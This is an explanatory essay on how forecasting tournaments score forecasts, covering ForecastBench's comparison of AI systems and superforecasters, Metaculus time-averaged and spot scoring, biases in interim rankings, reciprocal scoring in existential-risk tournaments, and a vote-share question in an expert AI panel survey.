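The institute first announced that the index was strictly proper, then withdrew the claim on 5 March after two readers objected. With a single question, the index is the probability given to the right answer, so it rewards people for reporting 0% or 100%. This distortion shrinks as the number of questions grows. With ten independent questions that each have a true probability of 70%, the best report is already very close to 70%.

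The mistake didn't affect the leaderboard, because the institute averages the Brier scores and then converts the average. Converting each question's score before averaging could have changed the order. Suppose one forecaster gives the right answer 70% on each of two questions, and another gives it 100% on one and 45% on the other. Averaging first gives them final scores of 70% and 61%. Converting first gives them 70% and 72.5%, so the second forecaster would win.

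The index can also change when the forecasts stay the same. The institute adds the average difficulty of all resolved market questions to adjusted scores to return them to the normal Brier scale. By August 2026 this average was 0.0769, so the superforecasters' adjusted score of −0.0173 became 0.0596 and their market index was 75.6%, down from 80.3% in April. Dominus shows that their forecasts and adjusted score had stayed the same, while the average difficulty had risen by 37% because the newly resolved questions were harder.

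This also affects comparisons between forecasters. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* converted the superforecasters' market index of 80.3% and the best AI's 75.8% back to Brier scores of 0.039 and 0.059, and concluded that the AI's error was about 50% larger. With August's average difficulty, the same two adjusted scores would have put the AI's error about 33% higher. Comparing forecasters by the difference between their adjusted scores is safer, because the average difficulty cancels out.

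### Fifty-seven questions with half the weight

ForecastBench scores market and dataset questions separately and gives each category half of the overall score. By August 2026, 57 of the superforecasters' market questions and 521 of their dataset questions had resolved. Each market question therefore made up about 0.88% of their overall score and each dataset question about 0.10%, so a market question counted roughly nine times as much. If all 578 questions had counted equally, the market questions would have made up about a tenth of the score.

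Giving market questions more weight makes sense because they more often require judgement about one-off events, whereas dataset questions suit AI systems, which can look up long data series and calculate how often something has happened before. But 57 outcomes are a small sample. Dominus's 95% interval for the superforecasters' adjusted market score runs from −0.035 to −0.002, so they may have beaten the market clearly or hardly at all. That uncertainty carries into their overall score, half of which comes from market questions.

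In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions. A test for a difference in accuracy between Cassi's system and the superforecasters gave *p* = 0.41. This result is consistent with equal accuracy but doesn't show it, because a comparison with very few questions would also fail to find a difference.

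Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, had argued against such comparisons since April. It objected that the human forecasts were a snapshot from 2024, while the AI developers could keep improving their systems and had since learned how the dataset questions work. The superforecasters also had many questions, little time and no teams, although research on superforecasting has found that teams do better than individuals. In its July reply, *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment added that some market questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, are really dataset questions. It also complained that nobody had checked whether the leading systems were just copying market prices.

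The institute had conceded some of this in its announcement, warning that the comparison with 2024 becomes less reliable over time and that the results fit parity better than an AI lead. It also promised a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026. Bastani and colleagues had reported the copying themselves. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt, and they wrote that this revealed little about the model's own ability. The scoring limits what a copier can gain because it subtracts the market's score, so a forecaster who exactly matches the market gets an adjusted score of zero.

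Dominus's figures make it unlikely that copying market prices alone explains the lead of Cassi's system, though the system may have used prices as a starting point. Its market index in August was 76.6%. A system that submitted the ten-day-old price in its prompt would have had about 70.9%, and one that submitted the exact price on the due date would have had 72.3%. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and some mentioned them in their explanations. Of 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the price they were shown, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

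The objection about old human forecasts doesn't apply to Metaculus's own contests, in which professional forecasters and bots answer the same questions at the same time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots in the summer 2026 contest by an average of 0.26 points per question (*p* = 0.935). The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Good Judgment had cited the professionals' large leads in these contests as evidence against parity, but the two most recent contests no longer support that argument. When Metaculus ranked people and bots individually, professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten.

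## When a question resolves: early answers, late entrants and interim rankings

The Baseline and Peer formulas score one forecast, but people on Metaculus can change their forecasts while a question is open. The site therefore uses a time-averaged score. It scores the forecast standing at each moment between the question's opening and its scheduled close, then averages the results.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Average |
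|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing forecast | none | 40% | 70% | 70% | 80% | |
| Baseline score | 0 | −32 | +49 | +49 | +68 | +27 |

The forecaster did nothing on day 4, but the 70% forecast from day 3 still applied and earned another +49. Day 1 counts as 0 because the forecaster had not yet entered.

The last forecast has little effect on such an average. Someone who entered on day 5 with 80% would have scored only +14. Metaculus announced the method in *New scoring system* (2016), explaining that it rewards people for predicting early and staying right, "rather than just sneaking in with a prediction at the end". Metaculus acknowledged that a last-minute forecast now hardly matters, and mentioned the idea of basing a fraction of the score on the final forecast.

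Entering early can still lower a score. Without the 40% forecast on day 2, this forecaster would have averaged +33. But a well-calibrated person who reports honestly can expect a Baseline score of at least 0 at every moment, so waiting lowers their score on average.

### "Why did I get a small score when I was right?"

Suppose a question is due to stay open for a year. A forecaster says 80% on the first day, and the event happens after three months. The forecast scores +68 for those three months, and Metaculus counts the other nine as 0, so the final score is +17. If the event had happened on the last day, the same forecast would have scored +68.

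The heading above is the title of an entry in the Metaculus FAQ. According to Sempere and Lawsen's *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021), Metaculus added the entry because new users so often expressed surprise at their scores. This is good evidence that the confusion recurs, though nobody seems to have counted how many users share it.

The zeros after an early Yes shrink good and bad scores alike, so a small score doesn't mean that the forecast was poor or that Metaculus penalised it. Someone who had said 5% in the example above would get −83 instead of −332. To see where the zeros come from in relative scores, Metaculus (2022) suggests imagining that the question stays open after the event and everyone switches to the known answer. From then on all the forecasts are the same, so everyone's relative score is 0.

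### Why the remaining time has to count

Averaging only over the time the question was actually open would give the forecaster in the example +68, but it would also let forecasters expect a higher score by misreporting their beliefs. Suppose an AI developer can reach a milestone only at mid-year or at year-end. The chance is 30% at mid-year and, if the milestone isn't reached then, 30% at year-end, or 51% overall. An honest forecaster reports 51% in the first half and, if the milestone is still open, 30% in the second. The next table shows how much of the final average comes from the first-half forecast.

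| Outcome | Chance | Weight of first-half forecast, open time only | Weight with the zeros counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached at mid-year | 30% | 1 | ½ |
| Reached at year-end | 21% | ½ | ½ |
| Not reached | 49% | ½ | ½ |

Let *q* be the first-half report. Under the log score with open time only, its contribution to the expected score is

0.30 ln *q* + 0.105 ln *q* + 0.245 ln(1 − *q*) = 0.405 ln *q* + 0.245 ln(1 − *q*)

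An expression of the form *a* ln *q* + *b* ln(1 − *q*) is highest at *q* = *a*/(*a* + *b*), so the best report is 0.405/0.65, or about 62%. With the zeros counted, the first term's weight falls from 0.30 to 0.15, and the contribution becomes

0.255 ln *q* + 0.245 ln(1 − *q*)

If the zeros count, the average score is highest at the honest answer, 0.255/0.5 = 51%. Reporting 62% instead then loses 1.9 Baseline points on average, but it gains 2.4 if only the time the question is open counts.

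The flaw is the same as when organisers give a question more weight because the event happened. Here the first-half forecast counts double whenever the answer is an early Yes. Any fixed score for the remaining time, not just 0, would fix this as long as it didn't depend on the forecast, because the first half would then always count for half.

The distortion is larger when a question might resolve very early. In Metaculus's example, Alex has a 20% chance of failing a performance review this week and immediately losing their job, and otherwise a 5% chance of losing it at the end of the year. The honest forecast is 24% this week and 5% afterwards. If only open time counted, this forecast would earn an expected +36, while forecasting 99% this week and 5% afterwards would earn +68. By the formula above, the best first-week forecast would then be 93%. With the zeros counted, the honest forecast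 earns an expected +56 and the 99% forecast earns +48.

Some platforms have used the flawed version. Sempere and Lawsen found in 2021 that Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, averaged Brier scores only over the time a question was open. On a year-long question about an event with a 10% chance of happening two weeks in and no chance after that, a forecaster there would have done best by starting at 74%. Sempere and Lawsen point to a possible real case, a question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office, where the early forecasts looked far too high to them. They doubted that anyone was doing this on purpose. This one question is weak evidence, since the forecasters may simply have thought he was likely to leave.

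Good Judgment replied that it already knew about the problem. It had raised the issue during the US intelligence agency's tournament, but the other participants voted against a correction. Its private platform for superforecasters used a proper scoring rule.

### Points that arrive sooner

Even with the zeros, honest forecasting is the best strategy only for people who don't mind when they get their points. Sempere and Lawsen quote a highly ranked forecaster's comment on whether the US government would file an antitrust suit against Apple, Amazon or Facebook. The forecaster wrote that a Yes would bring a lot of points, but that the question would take about five years to resolve No, and by then they probably wouldn't care.

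Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, looked for this kind of impatience among 202 active Metaculus forecasters. They compared 775 questions with a fixed date, such as elections, with 798 that could resolve Yes early but No only at the deadline. Events given a 25% chance happened 23.2% of the time on the fixed-date questions and 17.1% on the others. In their fitted model, an event with a true chance of 50% got an average forecast of about 52% if its date was fixed and 58% if it could happen early. The gap barely changed when they compared each person only with themselves and balanced the topics.

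That is strong evidence that people overestimate events that can happen at any time, but the evidence that impatience is the cause is weaker. Hoga and Lehmann acknowledge that a mental bias tied to such events could produce the same forecasts. They consider this implausible because forecasts were too low on a small set of questions that asked whether something would *not* happen. But people who simply expect too much change would make both errors.

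The size of the gap is another reason for doubt. In the milestone example, a forecaster who values a point received at mid-year 10% more than one received at year-end would do best to report 52% instead of 51%. The best report would be 57% only if they valued the earlier point almost 50% more. Some people may be that impatient for points on a website, but that is a large difference for half a year.

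Hoga and Lehmann's preferred remedy is to set a date, ask whether the event will have happened by then, and give out all rewards on that date. A survey that releases its scores only after the last deadline, as AI 2025 did, already works this way.

### What it costs to enter late

If points come in evenly, someone who joins a Metaculus tournament halfway through earns half the points they would have earned from the start, and therefore about 25% of the prize. Someone who joins a tenth of the way through earns 90% of the points and 81% of the prize.

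Sylvain wanted this penalty to be proportionally the same for good and mediocre forecasters. Squaring achieves that, because halving any total cuts its square to a quarter. Under an exponential formula, halving a total *T* would multiply the prize by exp(−*T*/2), so the best forecasters would lose the largest share of their prizes.

More points are probably available early on, though. Forecasts on a typical question move closer together as the deadline approaches, which leaves less room to beat the others, so a participant who misses the first half may miss out on more than half the points.

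Late entrants benefit from waiting because they can see more news. In AI 2025, people who answered after the o3 announcement had an advantage that early entrants couldn't make up. A time-averaged Peer score handles this better because it compares forecasts that were active at the same time, and early entrants can update when news breaks.

The drawback is that the score then also depends on how often people return to update their forecasts. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten complained that many of the previous year's forecasts looked like straight lines from a base rate down to zero, as time ran out for things to happen. Following such a line takes little insight, but it improves the score. In the milestone example, a forecaster who says 51% and forgets to lower it to 30% at mid-year loses an average of 4.6 Baseline points, more than twice the loss from exaggerating to 62% in the first half.

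Late entrants can also copy the community's forecast. Metaculus calculated in 2022 that a bot that only repeated the community median would have come first in one past tournament and won about 15% of the prize money. Metaculus now hides the community forecast at the start of many tournament questions. According to Metaculus, hiding it for 20% to 30% of each question's duration would have pushed even a slightly more sophisticated copying bot into the bottom half in two earlier tournaments. Under the current rules, anyone who waits for the median to appear scores zero for the hidden period.

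### Scoring a single moment

A spot score uses only the forecast standing at one chosen moment, so it needs no averaging or zeros. Metaculus normally chooses the moment when it reveals the community forecast, so participants have not yet been able to copy it. Each question's forecast has the same weight whenever the event happens, so someone who correctly predicted an early Yes gets full credit.

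Metaculus uses spot scores in its bot tournaments, now called FutureEval. In the first one, as Metaculus (2024) describes it, each question stayed open for 24 hours and only the final forecast counted. A bot that joined late missed whole questions rather than parts of them, which can lower its rank just as much. In spring 2026, Metaculus ranked 173 bots on 297 questions by the sum of their spot Peer scores. A bot called Preseen-Chestnut averaged 18.3 points, more than the bot in third place, but came fifth because it had answered only about 228 questions. Another, futuresearch, had an average good enough for the top five, but answered 51 questions and came 41st.

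The 2026 contest on Astral Codex Ten also uses a single snapshot of forecasts, but takes it on 17 January for every question, up to a year before some answers are known. Entering on 2 January brings no advantage over entering on the last evening, and participants who want to win should wait, or at least check their answers again just before the deadline.

The order of participants can change completely depending on when forecasts are scored. Suppose a question runs for a calendar year and the event happens on 31 December. The next table gives the Baseline scores of three invented forecasters under three designs.

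| Forecasts | Time-averaged | 17 January only | 31 December only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% all year | +49 | +49 | +49 |
| 95% from 1 November, nothing before | +15 | 0 | +93 |
| 60% from January, 80% from July, 95% from November | +51 | +26 | +93 |

The January snapshot rewards long-range judgement, and the first forecaster wins because nothing they did later counts. The time-averaged score rewards being right early and then keeping up with the news, so the third forecaster finishes slightly ahead. If only the last day is scored, the second forecaster ties with the third, even though the second's forecast was of no use to anyone for ten months. The bots' one-day window is most similar to the January snapshot, but it mainly tests how well a system can research an unfamiliar question quickly.

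*Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts in Prediction Tournaments* defines a good forecast as one that is accurate and made earlier than other good forecasts. Predicting an industry's annual sales to within 1% is more impressive a year before the figure is published than five days before. By that standard, scoring only the last day's forecasts is a poor design for a survey about AI progress. The choice between a snapshot and an average is harder, and depends on whether the organisers want to know who forecasts best far in advance or whose current forecast to trust on a typical day.

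### Why interim rankings tilt

Organisers and participants often want a ranking before the year is over. A question of the form "Will it happen by 31 December?" can resolve Yes at any time but usually resolves No only at the end, so nearly all of those resolved by mid-year will be Yes. The two AI 2025 questions that OpenAI settled within weeks of the survey's close were both of this form, and both resolved Yes. A ranking based on them in March 2025 would have put whoever gave the highest probabilities at the top.

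Suppose a survey asks five questions, each about whether AI will reach a different milestone by the end of the year. One forecaster, Fast, says 80% to all five, and another, Slow, says 40%. AI reaches two of the milestones by mid-year and never reaches the other three.

| | Fast: Brier / log | Slow: Brier / log |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-year, two questions resolved | 0.04 / −0.22 | 0.36 / −0.92 |
| Year-end, five questions resolved | 0.40 / −1.05 | 0.24 / −0.67 |

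Fast is far ahead at mid-year under both rules but clearly behind at year-end. Every question scored by July had resolved yes, so a participant who gave 100% to every question would have had a perfect score at that point.

The mid-year lead is no evidence of which forecaster is better, because Fast would have led after any Yes. Suppose each milestone has the chances from the earlier example, 30% by mid-year and 51% by year-end, and the five are independent. There is then an 83% chance that at least one is reached by mid-year, which puts Fast in front. But Slow has the better expected Brier score at year-end, 0.26 against 0.33.

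Counting the remaining time as 0 halves the gap but doesn't fix the problem, because both totals still leave out the questions that might resolve No. With time-averaged Baseline scores, Fast would have a total of +68 at mid-year and Slow would have −32.

*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) shows that the same effect can make good forecasts look bad. Lehmann simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew every true probability. While some deadlines were still in the future, the forecaster's probabilities seemed too low. In data from Metaculus, only 35 of 2,018 resolved questions had deadlines after the day he collected the data, but including them raised the share of events that happened by 1.47 percentage points. This effect can offset the overestimates that Hoga and Lehmann found, so an analyst who includes such questions may not notice that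 people's forecasts were too high.

Tests of AI forecasters on past questions have the same problem. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* compares it to a time traveller from 2035 asking whether we will find alien life before 2040. If the traveller already knows the answer, it must be yes, because nobody could know it was no until 2040. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published data set and 10% in another had answers that could be deduced this way.

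People who grade their own forecasts early can also get misleading results. In *Hurtling through 2026*, published by Planned Obsolescence, Cotra graded ten of her predictions for the year five months early, partly because news seemed to have refuted her forecast that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal. On closer inspection, that case was less clear. At that point, events could already have disproved a forecast that something wouldn't happen in 2026, but they couldn't yet have confirmed it. The same problem affected her forecast for the longest time horizon. Because a record can only rise, a year-end forecast can be proved too low at any time during the year, but it can't be proved too high until the year ends. Cotra may well have been too cautious about 2026, but a midyear review would make almost any forecaster seem too cautious.

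The simplest remedy is to leave out every question whose deadline hasn't passed, even if its answer is already known. Lehmann recommends this and notes that Metaculus makes such a correction in its public track record. In the five-question survey, it would mean no mid-year ranking.

Organisers who want an interim ranking can also ask for the probability that each milestone will be reached by 30 June. Those questions all resolve at mid-year, as Yes or No. Suppose Fast and Slow both think that a milestone not reached in the first half of the year is as likely to be reached in the second half as it was in the first. Their June probabilities would then be about 55% and 23%. If two questions resolved Yes and three No, they would be nearly tied, with mean Brier scores of 0.263 and 0.270.

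## Expert panels on questions that may not resolve for decades

Organisers can score a survey about the coming year once its deadlines pass. The Forecasting Research Institute has recruited two panels that also answer questions about 2040 or 2100. Few people will work hard today for a prize that arrives in 75 years, so the institute needs another way to reward good answers to those questions.

The first panel, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on threats to humanity's survival, such as AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first forecast alone and then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers later merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts,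 and the combined groups debated again and submitted new forecasts. The institute promised prizes for accuracy on the questions about 2024 and 2030, to be paid after those dates.

### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The institute published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* It reports accuracy as relative scores in standard deviations, which don't show how large anyone's errors were.

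Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference was not statistically significant. A comparison sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

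Individual participants did not beat two simple methods, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Using the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, perhaps enough to beat the no-change method but not the trend-based one.

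Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but which group did better varied by subject. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, superforecasters less so. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Both groups expected too little progress in AI, but the experts were closer. Three of the four AI questions were about benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension). The fourth was about when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025.

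The next table gives the probability that each group assigned to the progress that occurred. The last two columns show how far the superforecasters fell behind the experts when each probability is treated as a yes-or-no forecast.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts | Brier gap | Log gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 0.32 | 0.77 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 0.30 | 1.24 |
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 0.20 | 0.83 |
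| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 0.12 | 1.32 |

The experts beat the superforecasters on every question under both rules, but the questions where they lead most differ between the rules. Their lead on the olympiad question is the smallest under the Brier score and the largest under the log score, while their lead on QuALITY is the largest under the Brier score and the smallest under the log score. The experts had given the gold medal almost four times the probability that the superforecasters had, and when an unlikely event happens, such a ratio affects the log score far more than the Brier score. The olympiad accounts for 13% of the experts' total lead under the Brier score and 32% under the log score.

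The olympiad question also asked for a year, so any resolution by 2025 could only have favoured people who expected early success. Interim rankings are biased in the same way. This bias is a reason not to read too much into the experts' lead on the olympiad question.

### What a near-term score says about 2100

The institute had hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose long-term forecasts to trust. It sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

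That is decent evidence against a strong link between short-term accuracy and beliefs about 2100, but it can't rule out a modest one. With 169 people, a correlation near zero has a margin of error of about ±0.15. Luck in the accuracy scores also shrinks the measured correlation. If luck accounted for half of the variation in those scores, a true correlation of 0.2 between skill and belief would be measured as only about 0.14.

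*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives a more hopeful view of near-term questions. It recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, and treats knowing which forecasters best predict AI progress as a key input for weighting longer-range forecasts. It cites an experiment in which the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of benchmark results from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress by the widest margin. In the second year, machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, while superforecasters still expected too little progress.

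The two findings are compatible. The tournament's accuracy score mixed AI with hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, and a record on AI questions alone may be a better guide to later AI forecasts. Steinhardt's experiment and the tournament both suggest that superforecasters have underestimated how quickly benchmark results would improve. But a forecast of extinction by 2100 also depends on whether capable systems would be dangerous and whether people could control them, and neither study tested anyone's judgement on those questions.

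Even the outcome in 2100 will provide little evidence about who forecast better. Suppose one person gives a catastrophe a 3% chance and another gives it 0.3%. If it doesn't happen, the second person's log score is better by 0.027 and their Brier score by 0.0009. About 48 such questions would produce a log score gap as large as the one on the olympiad question. If the catastrophe is human extinction, the forecasts can be scored only if it doesn't happen.

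### Paying people to predict each other

Three months before the tournament began, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposed also scoring forecasters on how well they predict other forecasters' judgements. The main method it proposed for this was reciprocal scoring, which *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) had introduced for questions that nobody can resolve in time.

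The organisers recruit people with strong forecasting records and divide them into two groups that don't communicate. Everyone answers the same questions, knowing that their prize depends on the other group's answers. When the forecasts are in, the organisers take the median of each group and compare it with each forecast from the other group. In the simplest version, the penalty is

Reciprocal penalty = (*f* − *M*)²

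Here *f* is the participant's forecast and *M* is the other group's median. The organisers can pay the prizes the next day, because the formula doesn't contain the outcome.

A participant's best report under this formula is the value they expect *M* to have, which matches their own forecast of the outcome only if they expect the other group to find the truth. The method therefore needs people with good track records. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* calls the most accurate answer the Schelling point, meaning the answer people would converge on if they had to match each other without talking.

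Forecasters could also coordinate on other answers, as Karger and colleagues show with an example. Anna, Bob and Charlie must predict how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. A lazy answer is 0, a quick web search gives 100 million, and careful modelling gives 500 million. If all three say 0, none of them can gain by switching, and the same is true of 100 million and 500 million. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the careful work, and that careful work always leads to the same number, then the three can win only by answering 500 million.

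### The pull towards the obvious answer

The main objection to reciprocal scoring is that it can reward people for conforming. The olympiad question illustrates this, although the institute could score that one against the actual outcome. An expert who gave the gold medal a 50% chance would have had a Brier score of 0.25, far better than the score for either group's forecast. The same answer would have received a reciprocal penalty of 0.23 when scored against the superforecasters' 2.3%, while an expert who copied the superforecasters would have received no penalty.

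Karger and colleagues discuss this problem for someone with private information, such as an article in a language few others can read. They propose large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. This calculation slightly overstates the benefit of large teams, because one person's discovery doesn't move a team's median until many teammates have accepted it.

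They also give a mathematical model in which participants care about both the truth and matching the others, and in which everyone does best to report their own evidence. The model assumes that participants share no prior information about the answer, but this is rarely true of public questions, and the result changes without this assumption.

Suppose everyone has read a published estimate of 5% for some risk, and one participant also has private evidence, equally reliable, that points to 25%. Her honest estimate is 15%, halfway between the two. The other participants have private evidence too, but she doesn't know what it is, so she expects their answers to be closer to the published figure than hers. She therefore moves her answer towards 5%, and the others reason the same way. If they all care equally about truth and about matching, she reports about 12%. If they care only about the prize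 for matching, everyone reports 5%, and the organisers learn nothing beyond the published estimate.

The method therefore depends heavily on people who care about being right for its own sake. Karger and colleagues recommend choosing such people, and suggest further safeguards against laziness and cheating, including anonymous teams and prizes for well-argued explanations.

### How reciprocal scoring did in tests

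Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on ten questions whose answers would be known by the end of the month, such as the oil price, the temperature in Sydney and the number of new COVID-19 cases in India. They assigned 1,284 people at random to three groups. In the first, the five people closest to the actual outcomes would each win $100. In the second, the prizes would go to the five people closest to a panel of superforecasters. In the third, the prizes would be awarded by lottery.

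The main measure was the squared error of each person's median forecast, rescaled so that lower is better. The typical score was −0.53 for people rewarded for accuracy, −0.52 for those under reciprocal scoring and −0.34 for those in the lottery. The difference between the first two was not significant (*p* = 0.40), and both groups spent a little over 40 minutes on the survey. Reciprocal scoring therefore seems to have motivated people about as well as a prize for accuracy.

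On a second measure, which used the whole range of each forecast, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse (−0.51 against −0.61, *p* = 0.03), but this measure is not proper. Participants gave five values for each quantity, ranging from one they thought the outcome had a 5% chance of falling below to one they thought it had a 95% chance of falling below. The measure adds up the squared distance of each value from the outcome. In the paper's example, someone answers 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 degrees and the temperature turns out to be 75, which gives a total of 1,125. Answering 80 five times would have given 125. On at least seven of the ten questions, the typical range was wider under reciprocal scoring than under the accuracy prize. The worse result on this measure may therefore show only that people gave wider ranges, which is not necessarily a fault.

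A more serious limitation is that the superforecasters on the target panel were competing for accuracy prizes. Participants were therefore predicting the forecasts of people who were trying to predict the facts, on questions about the same month. In a tournament about 2100, the groups would be predicting each other's forecasts.

The second test was closer to that situation. In the summer of 2020, Karger and colleagues asked two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters how many Americans would die of COVID-19, and how 13 policies or combinations of policies would change that number. Each team's prizes depended on the other team's medians. The two teams ranked the policies similarly by estimated lives saved in 2020, with a rank correlation of 0.83.

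Karger and colleagues reasonably take this convergence as a sign that the forecasts are stable, but it is weak evidence that they are accurate, because the prize rewards agreement and both teams had read many of the same epidemiological models. The forecasts of deaths can be checked, and they were far too low. The combined median for 2020 was 280,000, against just under 379,000 reported deaths, and for 2021 it was about 110,000, against 317,000 by the end of September. Forecasters under ordinary scoring might have made the same mistake, since other projections at the time were similar.

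After the second test, 19 participants completed an anonymous survey. Twelve said they had always reported exactly what they believed. Seven said they sometimes hadn't, which is a lot for a group chosen for its commitment to accuracy. Those seven put the average difference between belief and report at 15%, which Karger and colleagues call minimal.

### Questions that people's opinions resolve

Some long-range questions can resolve only if someone makes a judgement. One of the tournament's questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 the existence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The question is clear enough to score, but the answer depends on Bostrom's opinion as well as on progress in AI.

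The institute's second panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, leaves some of these judgements to its own members. One question from its second wave asked what share of the expert panellists would agree, by the end of 2030, that a given weakness was a serious limitation of the best AI systems. Unlike reciprocal scoring, in which panellists predict each other's guesses beforehand, this method has them vote after several years of events. The result will still depend on who remains on the panel, and the number of experts who completed a survey fell by 23% between the first wave and the second.

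Most of the panel's pay doesn't depend on accuracy. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, an expert who completes a full year of monthly surveys gets $2,000, or about $167 per survey. Superforecasters get half as much, although they typically spend 90 minutes on a survey, compared with 44 for experts. Members of the public get $8. The institute also awards prizes for the best written explanations in every wave and prizes for accuracy once it can resolve a question, so for a question about 2030, the explanation prizes come years earlier. People and language models judge the explanations by criteria that the institute keeps secret so that nobody can tailor an explanation to them.

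### A vote share is not a probability

In the survey's first wave, panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in weeks. Panellists then predicted what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. On average, experts predicted 23% for rapid and 28% for slow.

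When the institute published the results in November 2025, it wrote that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a post on an online forum, argued that the experts had predicted a share of votes, not a probability. A candidate forecast to get 55% of the vote might have a 70% or 90% chance of winning, but not a 55% chance.

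titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, works through the difference with numbers much like these. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid", because a few people will disagree. If it doesn't, she expects 20% to choose it anyway. The average share she should expect is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

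That is also her best answer if the institute scores the question by squared error, as titotal reports. Under absolute error, her best answer would be the median, 20%. Both answers differ from the 23% chance she gives to rapid progress.

Working backwards is harder still, because the same predicted share can come from very different beliefs.

| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing it if progress is not rapid | Chance of rapid progress behind an answer of 23% |
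|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 50% | 5% | 40% |

The two numbers match only in the first row, where the panel is unanimous and always right. This also answers a puzzle in the forum post. Its author imagined asking what share of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain volcano has erupted, and thought that someone who sees a 51% chance of an eruption should answer 100%. That is correct under absolute error, but under squared error the best answer is 51%, the same as the probability of an eruption. But experts are likely to agree far less about which of three long descriptions best fits the state of AI than about whether a volcano has erupted.

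There is good evidence that the question was confusing, but we can't tell how many respondents misread it. titotal points out that the report described the question in two different ways, neither of which matched the survey, so respondents could easily have been confused too. The superforecaster David Mathers said that he had misread it. The descriptions of the scenarios made the question three and a half pages long, and nothing at the end reminded people what they were supposed to estimate. If most people gave their own probability of rapid progress instead, the original sentence about a 23% chance may have been close to what they believed.

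By 2 December 2025 the institute had changed its text to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Its researchers defended the question on the grounds that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, which would leave a direct question with no agreed answer to score. They also argued that the panel's collective judgement deserves more trust than any one member's, and that one question out of 18 had little effect on the report's main findings. titotal accepts much of this, but would have asked for the probability of each scenario first, then added questions about the panel's votes for scoring. That seems the better design, because a direct probability is more useful here, even unscored, than a scored answer nobody can interpret.

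The Forecasting Research Institute avoided part of the problem in the panel's eighth wave, in spring 2026, by asking for the probability that more than half of the panellists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The median answer was 80% for both experts and superforecasters. The vote can only pass or fail, so the institute can score the answers with the usual rules, but they are forecasts of majority opinion. Someone who is 80% sure that AGI will exist by then, and who thinks the majority has a 10% chance of being wrong whether or not it does, should answer 74%.

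## Why the top of a leaderboard is not always the best forecaster

Reciprocal scoring rewards participants for agreeing with others, while a prize for first place can reward them for disagreeing, because nobody can finish ahead of people whose answers they share. Under a proper scoring rule, honest answers maximize a participant's expected score, but not always their chance of coming first, so someone who mainly wants to win may do better with answers they don't believe.

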